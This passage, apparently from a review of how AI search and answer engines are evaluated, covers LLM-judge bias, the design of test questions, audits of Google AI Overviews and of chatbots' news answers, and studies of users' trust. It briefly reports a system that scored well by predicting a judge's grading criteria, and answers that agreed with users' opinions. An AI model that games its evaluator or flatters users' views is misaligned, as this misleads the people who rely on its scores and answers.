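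The counts published by Thakur and colleagues imply that GPT-4o accepted about 74.5 percent of the pairs that people graded as fully supported and 26.6 percent of the rest. Suppose it examines 1,000 new pairs and reports full support for 60 percent:

p = (0.60 − 0.266) / (0.745 − 0.266) = 0.334 / 0.479 ≈ 0.70

The corrected rate is 70 percent, which is higher than the observed rate even though this judge is lenient overall. When most sentences have support, the judge rejects more supported sentences than it accepts unsupported ones. When the observed rate is below about 51 percent, the correction lowers it, so an observed 40 percent becomes 28 percent.

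Correcting the rate also increases its uncertainty. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the observed 60 percent is about 3 points. Dividing by 0.479 raises it to more than 6, and uncertainty about t and f adds to that. If t and f were nearly equal, the judge's verdicts would carry almost no information, and no correction could recover the true rate.

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new material. Those rates would change if the new answers contained more near misses, so it is safer to have people grade a random sample from the audit itself. If those graders are wrong, the formula reproduces their errors.

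Some validations use precision and recall instead. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), a judge that linked documents to nuggets had about 69 percent precision and about 90 percent recall, so it marked about 1.3 times as many links (0.90/0.69) as human assessors would have found.

#### Favoritism and circular grading

A judge might be lenient with answers from its own model family. Comparing average grades cannot establish this, because some models write better answers than others. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) therefore had several judges grade the same answers. The models that wrote the answers had received sources with a planted contradiction, while the judges saw only the original sources. Judges were not more lenient with answers from their own model. This is reassuring for checking claims against a source, but it doesn't rule out favoritism when a judge picks the answer it prefers.

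Preference judgments vary with the language model used as the judge, even within one model family. Zendel and colleagues compared one of their systems with a baseline on 20 questions. The system won 17.5 percent of the comparisons when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The order of the answers also affected the results. In a different test, the same system won 38 percent of the comparisons that had a winner when its answers came first and 77 percent when they came second. Researchers can reduce this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

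Using several judges also helps. Google DeepMind introduced FACTS Grounding in December 2024 to test whether long answers stay within a supplied document. It averaged the verdicts of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But judges from different developers can make the same errors. In the regraded disagreements, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human assessors.

Circular grading is a greater risk when a system writes answers with the same method the judge uses to grade them. *Insider Knowledge* reports that a system designed to score well with a judge got nearly perfect scores once it had, or could predict, the nuggets or the judge's instructions. Many answer-writing systems now extract nuggets as they work, so a high score may partly reflect how well the system predicted the grading criteria.

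### Which questions, and how many times

An engine can give a different answer each time, so a single test run is only a sample. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's search and Gemini once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. In one sample on running gear, OpenAI's search gave 9.5 percent of its citations to Tom's Guide and 6.0 percent to Runner's World. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 5.5 to 12.5 percent and 4.0 to 8.0 percent, so the difference could be due to chance. Sielinski works for a company that measures such visibility, but the finding is a reason not to read too much into such measurements. The cited pages had mostly not changed, so the variation came from the engines.

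Repeating questions reduces the noise from this variation but does nothing about the luck of which questions were chosen. With m questions and r runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√(B/m + W/(m · r))

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. With the invented values B = 0.09 and W = 0.04:

| Design | Answers to grade | Standard error |
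|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 3.6 points |
| 100 questions, five times each | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 500 questions, once each | 500 | 1.6 points |

For the same amount of grading, adding new questions improves an overall score more than repeating old ones. Repeating a question is necessary to find out whether a user would get the same answer tomorrow.

Reference answers also go out of date. When the library changes its hours, an answer of "noon to four" becomes wrong, and the test penalizes an engine that answers from the new timetable. A fixed document collection, like those used in TREC, prevents this, but it cannot be used to test how well an engine keeps up with the web.

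Published test questions can leak into training data or search results. Liu and colleagues took some of their questions from a Reddit forum and sent them to the engines as soon as they were posted, before a search index could contain the discussion. They also turned the titles of WikiHow guides into keywords, because the original titles led engines to copy the guides. Test questions can also leak indirectly. Before submitting to TREC 2026, Zendel and colleagues trained their retriever on searches that their own agents had made for 95 of the 119 test questions. They used no human relevance grades, but they acknowledge that this overlap limits what their retrieval test can show.

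The mix of easy and hard questions shifts every score and can reverse a ranking. Take two invented engines:

| Engine | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Score with 80% easy | Score with 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 77.5% |
| B | 90% | 75% | 87% | 82.5% |

Engine A can beat engine B on one test and lose to it on another because the tests contain different mixes of questions. A test made of questions that earlier models got wrong, such as SimpleQA, overstates how often an engine fails in everyday use, while a test of common questions with obvious sources can miss the failures that matter most. If a test reports a separate score for each type of question, readers can weight the scores to match their own searches.

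## What audits of deployed answer engines have found

Audits of deployed answer engines report failure rates from less than 10 percent to 90 percent. Much of the spread comes from the questions the auditors chose, how much of each cited page the grader read, and whether one bad claim counts as a single error or makes the whole answer a failure. Because auditors cannot see the passages the model read, they can test whether an answer is correct and supported by the pages it cites, but not whether the model actually used those pages to write it.

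### How often AI Overviews appear

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 searches from its public list of trending topics in the United States, and 13.7 percent produced an AI Overview. A few months earlier, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, had got one for 51.5 percent of 5,000 searches that real users had typed. The type of search accounts for most of the difference:

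| Searches | Share with an overview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' searches | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Complex questions from Reddit | 94.6% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Shopping keywords | 17.4% | Grossman and colleagues |
| "What is the politician [name] known for?" | 93.8% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Trending topics, December 2025 | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
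| The same, phrased as questions | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| The same, on politics | 7.5% | Xu and colleagues |

Trending searches are usually short and about current events, and more than half of those in the 2026 study were about sports. Google says it holds back overviews on rapidly changing subjects. The 51.5 percent figure is probably closer to everyday searching, although the queries behind it come from a collection published in 2020.

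The two figures for politics are far apart for the same reason. A question about what a politician is known for has a fairly settled answer, while a trending political search is often about something that happened that morning. Overviews also become more common as a story ages. Grossman and colleagues found them for 4.8 percent of topics that had been trending for up to five days and 12.7 percent of those that had been trending longer.

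Google's caution doesn't prevent every error on current events. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim that he had won.

### Whether the cited pages support the overviews

To check support, Xu and colleagues saved the overviews together with the text of the pages they cited. The model Grok 4.1 Fast split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, then compared each claim with the full text of every page cited in the same overview. It found 11.0 percent of the claims unsupported, which is the total of the last three rows here:

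| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Supported in less exact terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a page gives for 2025 |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, but one page says 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page describes a single loop around it |
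| Not mentioned | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The test is lenient in some ways. It counts the Oscars example as supported, and it passes a claim if any page cited in the overview supports it, even when the link beside the claim leads to a different page. Grok also missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of overviews, so those facts went unchecked.

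Other parts of the method make the overviews look worse than they are. The software didn't read social media posts, although about 60 percent of the contradicted or unmentioned claims came from overviews that cited at least one such post. If the posts supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent. The software also wrongly marked some claims from weather searches as unsupported, because Google took current values from live data and the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. Only 48.2 percent of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, counted as supported.

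Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. Grok never rejected a claim that they considered supported, but it had labeled only 20 of the 100 claims clearly supported, and the reviewers disagreed with one of those labels. If one in 20 such claims had no support, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be about 4 points higher. A range of roughly 5 to 15 percent is therefore easier to defend than exactly 11 percent.

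Claims about health were supported 94.8 percent of the time and claims about politics 93.7 percent, both above average. The health figure comes from only 74 overviews and doesn't show that the advice was medically correct.

### The quality of the cited sites

Xu and colleagues also compared the websites cited in overviews with those in the ordinary results on the same page. They used a credibility score that runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The cited sites scored higher than the first page as a whole, but lower than the results at the top of it:

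| Ordinary results included | Sites cited in overviews | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Half of first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14 percent of the overviews' citations. These platforms lower the average credibility score for the whole page, but someone who clicks only the first few results would reach sites at least as credible as those in the overview. The score covers only 60 percent of the overviews' links and 49 percent of the ordinary ones. A different measure, based on how news sites link to each other, showed no significant difference between overviews and ordinary results.

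Politicians are one subject on which overviews may use slightly worse sources than ordinary search. Grossman's group rated 11.4 percent of the overviews' sources as questionable, compared with 10.6 percent of ordinary results and 15.0 percent of the sources that Gemini used. Only about half of the sources had a rating.

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and support for claims are largely independent, so better sources alone would not stop unsupported claims. However, their topic averages suggest some connection. The five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. These averages don't show whether a better source makes an individual claim more likely to be supported.

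### Whether the overviews are correct

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. The newspaper's article, republished in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that 85 percent of overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

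The article describes an analysis of 4,326 searches. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the detailed February results cover the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess. Oumi kept an overview only if every citation linked to a particular fragment of text on a page, as many do, and the software could find that text. GPT-5 compared each answer with the answer key, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the fragments.

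| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

"Correct" here refers only to the answer to the question. Oumi didn't check whether the other facts in an overview were true. The fragments supported 67 percent of 4,876 individual claims.

Some errors came from unclear or inconsistent sources, and others from misreading a source that had the correct information. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one gave no date, another was vague, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview linked to the right website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

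Oumi also estimated, according to the *Times*, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. A 9 percent error rate on 5 trillion searches a year would produce that many, but only if every search displayed an overview and was as hard as a SimpleQA question. Neither is true, so the real number should be much lower.

#### The rise from 37 to 56 percent

The most widely repeated result is that overviews became harder to verify as they became more accurate. The *Times* wrote that 37 percent of correct answers lacked full support under Gemini 2 and 56 percent under Gemini 3. Webb's figures show that this comparison covers the 158 questions for which Oumi got a usable overview in both rounds. The percentages are shares of all 158 overviews in each round, not of the correct ones. Among correct answers, the share lacking full support rose from about 42 to 60 percent.

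A change of 19 points is larger than chance would normally produce in 158 questions, but these questions are less than 4 percent of the SimpleQA set and may not be typical. Longer overviews also fail more often, because an overview fails if any one of its claims lacks support. If each claim independently has an 80 percent chance of support, 49 percent of overviews with three claims will fail and 59 percent of those with four. Some of the rise could therefore come from Gemini 3 writing more. Claim counts for the 158 questions would settle this, but Webb does not give them.

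#### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. A spokesperson also said that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark", as quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

Errors in the answer key probably matter little, since OpenAI estimated their rate at about 3 percent. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 points of their scores on Google's corrected version. He defends the judge, HallOumi++, with a manual check of 25 correct overviews, in which it made no false positive judgments and about 3 percent false negatives. That is encouraging, but 25 overviews is a small sample for a study whose main finding depends on the judge.

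Google's point that the questions aren't representative is stronger, and Webb's reply doesn't address it. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, so a 9 percent error rate on them is weak evidence of how often AI Overviews are wrong in ordinary searches.

Webb acknowledges that Google's model may read more of a page than the fragment it links to. The 67 percent therefore measures how often the linked text contains the evidence, and the rest of the page may support some of the other claims.

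### News questions

#### Identifying articles from excerpts

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran one of the most quoted tests, which Columbia Journalism Review published in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

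The 60 percent figure comes from a test of one unusual skill, finding the source of an exact passage, though people often cite it as a general error rate for AI search. An index of words suits that task, while a model that searches by meaning may find other articles on the same event. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers. In those cases it was better to decline, but the tools seldom did. They sometimes invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. The test is therefore better evidence about whether the tools decline when they should and credit the right source than about whether their answers to ordinary questions are true.

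#### Answers graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested more ordinary questions based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added opinions that the source didn't contain.

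They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing caused the most trouble, with significant problems in 31 percent, followed by accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). One assistant accounts for much of the total:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
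| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything, which counted as a sourcing problem even if the statement was true. The four assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers.

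Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, three of the assistants still identified him as the current pope in answers to some of the broadcasters. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The assistants also made significant errors with quotations in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Perplexity, for instance, attributed statements about a strike in Birmingham to a trade union and the city council, but the journalists could not find those statements anywhere.

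Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would not do and which gave the assistants an extra way to fail. But broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test, which helped the assistants. The graders also worked for organizations with an interest in how these products treat their journalism. That interest could influence judgments about tone or missing context, but it is no reason to doubt the graders on plain facts such as the pope's death.

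The audit left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show one for current news. There is little sign of a follow-up audit so far. The EBU still relied on the 2025 results when it called for new rules on AI in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

In a newer study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent failed.

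### Research reports, medicine and law

Deep research agents write long reports, so they have more opportunities to cite badly. *DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), split the systems' replies to 303 questions into statements and checked them against the listed sources. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support their statement, ranged from 40 to 80 percent across the systems. Deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but they still mostly presented one side of debate questions.

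In medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several language models in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its statements and nearly half of its responses still lacked full support.

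Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When a results page had both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, the two were inconsistent with each other in 33 percent of cases. In those cases, at least one may have been misleading, even if each matched its own source. Only 11 percent of the overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

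Legal research tools search curated databases instead of the open web, so weak sources should be less of a problem. In *Hallucination-free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, counting true statements whose citations didn't support them. All the products in these four studies have changed since, so the figures are better evidence of where such systems fail than of how often they fail now.

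### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the headline figures answer different questions:

| Reported by | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% |
| EBU | An answer with a significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Webb | A claim that the linked fragments don't support | 33% |
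| Bloomberg Government | An election answer with a factual error | 36% |
| EBU | An answer with any significant problem | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues | An overview with at least one unsupported claim | 58% |
| Columbia Journalism Review | A wrong identification of an article | Over 60% |
| Webb | An overview that is wrong or has an unsupported claim | 61% |
| Bloomberg Government | An election answer with an error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

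#### Claims or whole answers

Xu and colleagues' data produce both 11 and 58 percent from the same overviews and the same verdicts. If each claim has a probability e of lacking support, and claims are independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims in an answer. With e at 11 percent and the average of 13 claims per overview, the formula gives 78 percent. The actual figure is lower because unsupported claims cluster: 2.7 percent of overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, while 42 percent had support for all of them.

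The claim rate is more useful for judging how far to trust a particular sentence. The answer rate shows how often a reader who checks everything will find a fault, but it makes short answers look better. The overviews in Oumi's study averaged only three claims, so its answer rate would probably have been higher still if they had been as long as those in the other study.

#### The whole page or a fragment

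Even when both studies count claims, Oumi found 33 percent unsupported, while Xu and colleagues found 11 percent. Oumi's judge read only the linked fragments, and Xu and colleagues' judge read whole pages. If a fragment gives the year of an event but the city appears two paragraphs earlier on the page, a sentence stating both facts fails Oumi's test and passes Xu and colleagues' test.

It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because nobody has graded the same overviews both ways. The questions and judge models also differed. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which few pages may cover, while trending searches are about events that many news sites have just described.

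#### The choice of questions

The EBU's results varied widely by question, even with the same assistants and graders. Leaving aside sourcing, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 percent for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had changed repeatedly, and 48 percent for whether Trump was starting a trade war. A test with more questions like the World Cup one could have halved the headline rate without any change in the products.

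### Which comparisons over time are sound

Oumi's two rounds used the same questions and method four months apart, so the rise in correct answers from 85 to 91 percent is fairly credible. Accuracy on the 158 shared questions also rose, from 89 to 94 percent, but with so few questions a change that small could be due to chance. Full support probably did fall on those questions, but the size of the fall is uncertain for the reasons given above.

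The BBC can compare its own part of the EBU audit with a test it ran in December 2024. Answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237, a larger drop than chance would likely produce. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance. The products also changed between the rounds, in most cases from paid or business versions to free ones. The later questions had to be chosen further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

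Comparisons between different studies are much weaker evidence of progress. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues found that 51.5 percent of sentences from four early answer engines were fully supported, while a 2026 study found support for 89 percent of claims in AI Overviews. The studies used different engines, questions, graders and units, so the higher figure may not reflect progress.

Individual overviews also change from day to day. When the same trending search produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in 0.06 percent of cases, and the same set of pages was cited in 0.24 percent. Averages over thousands of overviews can still be stable, but if an auditor finds a faulty answer corrected on a later day, that is little evidence that Google fixed the cause.

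### Baselines from ordinary search and human answers

A failure rate of 10 or 40 percent is hard to judge without knowing how people would have done without the answer engine. The Decoder noted that Oumi's study has no such baseline for ordinary search. The study does allow a rough comparison with a model that doesn't search. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 was wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the overviews, though the questions were not identical.

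The Tow Center tested the AI tools only on excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The tools therefore failed on a task that a user could have done by pasting the text into Google. But because the Tow Center chose excerpts that Google could find, the test can't show how much better Google would do than the AI tools on excerpts chosen at random.

In a test on foreign propaganda by NPR and NewsGuard, by contrast, chatbots did better than search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent, while four search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15 percent. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. A page of results failed only if its relevant links offered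 nothing but false information, which was a lenient standard because a page could pass with one accurate link that the user might never open. The test used 30 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that a written answer can do better than a list of links when the question contains a falsehood.

None of these audits had people answer the same questions and then had graders mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them. It is therefore unknown how often the same graders would have found a "significant problem" in answers from a journalist with an hour and a search engine. The EBU report acknowledges that news organizations occasionally make the same kinds of errors, and argues that they also have procedures for correcting them.

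## Whether users are better served

An audit that counts the errors in written answers doesn't show whether the people who asked would have done better with a page of links. That depends on what they wanted, since a written answer can help with one goal and hinder another. Someone checking the library's hours wants to save time, and someone buying a car wants to choose the right one. A patient with a new diagnosis may want to understand it, and a voter may want to hear the case for and against a tax.

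Clicks are a poor measure of whether a search succeeded, because a user who leaves without clicking may have found the answer on the results page, such as opening hours, or may have given up. Researchers call the first outcome "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a measure that predicts which searches without a click were successful, and compares it with how often users came back in 12 online experiments. In one experiment, a new ranking model raised clicks but lowered predicted good abandonment. In another, clicks fell and predicted good abandonment rose.

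### Speed and accuracy

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) is one of the oldest experiments on time and accuracy, and the clearest. The researchers randomly gave 90 people either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose. Each person compared five pairs of cars, looking for the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. The first four comparisons were routine, but the fifth included a car for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

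| Result | Written answers | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choice, routine cases | 95% | 92% |
| Right choice, case where the tool tended to err | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The difference on routine choices could be due to chance, so when the written answers were right, they halved the time people took without measurably worsening their choices. On the last choice, 30 of the 51 people with written answers searched only once. All 30 followed what they read, which led 23 of them to the wrong car. The cargo space given was suspiciously small for such a large car, but nobody who saw the wrong figure looked it up again. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

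Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool errs and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one question in ten is like the fifth choice. Over 100 questions, users of written answers would save about three hours and make about five more wrong decisions, or one for every 40 minutes saved. The time saved justifies the extra mistakes for trivia but not for medicine.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and the tool apparently worked without access to web pages, so current engines should make fewer errors. The experiment is better evidence of what people do when a fluent answer is wrong than of how often current engines err. Greater accuracy might make people even less inclined to check answers.

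### Learning and opinions

People may learn less from a written answer than from a search, even when the answer is correct. In *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People researched a subject such as planting a vegetable garden, using a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read summaries reported shallower knowledge and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less original and less likely to be adopted by others. The effect appeared even when both groups had the same core facts, and adding web links to the summaries did not remove it.

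Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work of finding and combining sources, which a summary does for the reader. The experiments measured people's sense of their own knowledge and the quality of their advice soon after reading, so they don't show how much people remembered months later.

Written answers can also affect which views people encounter. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions in conversational search than in conventional search, and that a model whose answers agreed with their opinions strengthened this tendency. Xu and colleagues cite another experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted readers' attitudes and support for policies. Good information should sometimes change people's minds, so such a shift isn't harmful in itself, but it matters more when the summary takes its slant from the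 question.

Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, examined a week of Google results from January 2026. Searches that used conspiracy theorists' vocabulary, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced notably different overviews from neutral searches on the same subject. Most overviews rejected the conspiracy theories, though often they did little more than call them "misinformation". Of the overviews about 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea, 12.5 percent presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate, so showing several views is not always an improvement. The ordinary results had problems too, including links to videos and posts that promoted the theories.

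### How often people open the cited pages

Readers could in principle correct for all this by opening the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often when the page had an overview (26 percent of visits, compared with 16 percent).

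The 1 percent figure is probably too low. The researchers retrieved the overviews in April, after the visits, and counted clicks on at most three cited links. Overviews often cite different pages from one day to the next, so some clicks must have gone to sources that no longer appeared. But even if the true rate were five times as high, users would still not check a cited source in 95 percent of visits.

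Links influence people who don't open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults results for nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted an AI answer more, and were more willing to share it, when it included references. Invalid or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

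A citation therefore protects a reader only if someone checks it. Suppose that 1,000 people read an overview with a false statement that the cited page contradicts. At the rate in the browsing study, about ten would open a cited page, perhaps not the relevant one, and the other 990 would be reassured by a link they hadn't opened. On Wikipedia, one careful reader can correct a mistake for everyone who comes later. An overview offers less of this protection, because the engine may write a different text for the next person.

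### Highlighted doubts

An engine could instead point out which statements need checking. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti's group highlighted measurements in red when the model, this time GPT-3, had given them a probability of 50 percent or less. One version also highlighted the more probable measurements in green. On the choice where the tool tended to err, 26 percent of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53 percent with red alone and 58 percent with both colors.

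The improvement came from people searching again. Among those whose first search asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting searched again about the difficult choice, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none. On the preceding choice, where the answer was right, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so. The highlighting thus led people to search again mostly where they needed to, though about half of these users still didn't check the difficult choice.

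The researchers had arranged for any further search to use correct measurements, so checking helped more reliably than it would on the web. A model's probabilities are also little help in detecting false information that it has copied accurately from a page.

Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain text lowered people's trust, but people also clicked less and spent less time on the results. Trust fell even when the display also marked confident statements. Participants rated the answers but didn't have to use them to make a decision, which may explain why their doubts didn't lead them to investigate. A useful warning has to lower trust in false statements more than in true ones, and the experiment did not measure that.

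### Comparing sources or getting an answer

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made the strongest general case against written answers in *Situating Search* (2022), before most of the products existed. They were replying to the Google researchers who had proposed replacing the index with a language model. They argued that search is part of a longer process in which people often don't know at the start exactly what they need. Looking through results helps them refine the question, see where information comes from and find things they weren't looking for. Someone considering knee surgery might find a hospital's advice, a clinic's advertisement and a patients' forum, and learn from the differences. A single answer removes that experience even if every sentence is true, so a more accurate model would not meet the objection.

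The usual reply is that most searches don't require research. Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) classified queries to the AltaVista search engine and found that about 20 percent were attempts to reach a particular website, 30 percent to do something such as shop or download a file, and 48 percent to find information. Many of the people looking for information presumably needed only a fact. For such searches, people would gladly avoid having to compare sources.

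The car experiment supports the reply on routine choices, where people using links took twice as long with no measurable gain. But on the last choice, people using links almost always found the right figure. This result supports Shah and Bender, and the experiments on learning support them more directly.

A list of links lets people compare sources, but they do so less than the argument might suggest. In a field experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), people whose overviews were hidden clicked only 0.61 outside links per search, and 54 percent of their searches led to no outside clicks. They could still compare the extracts in the results, and one piece of research may take several searches.

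Broder's figures don't fully answer Shah and Bender either, because Google rarely shows overviews to people looking for a particular website. In 11,372 searches from seven countries, Li and Aral got AI results for 4 percent of queries for a particular site, 5 percent of shopping queries, 51 percent of health queries and 56 percent of general knowledge queries. Overviews are therefore much more common for health and general knowledge queries, where some people want a quick fact and others need to learn or judge. Both groups may type the same words, so an engine can't reliably tell them apart.

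### Fewer clicks and the supply of pages

Agarwal and Sen designed their experiment to measure what overviews do to websites. They recruited 1,065 US users of desktop Chrome in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest had to use AI Mode. About 42 percent of searches triggered an overview, with these results:

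| Outcome per search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent. A later version of the analysis, summarized in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, gives 39.8 percent. The two groups behaved much alike on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. People didn't search more when they had overviews, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost visits. Across all searches, with or without overviews, clicks to websites fell by roughly 15 percent. The remaining visitors were no more engaged with the sites they reached.

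The two groups reported nearly identical satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. In the car experiment, people much preferred written answers. The results may differ because that experiment replaced the links with an answer, while Google's overviews appear above the links. The car task also required a calculation from several measurements, which is unusually tedious to do by hand.

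The satisfaction result is limited because people rated two weeks of searching as a whole, including the majority of searches that never triggered an overview, and over 95 percent either noticed no change or were unsure. Such a survey could easily miss a saving of a few seconds per search, and it couldn't measure whether people got more right answers. Still, if overviews were a large improvement, somebody would probably have missed them. The people assigned to AI Mode dropped out at a much higher rate, and some installed other extensions to get around it, but they had to use it for every search, including those where a conversation doesn't help.

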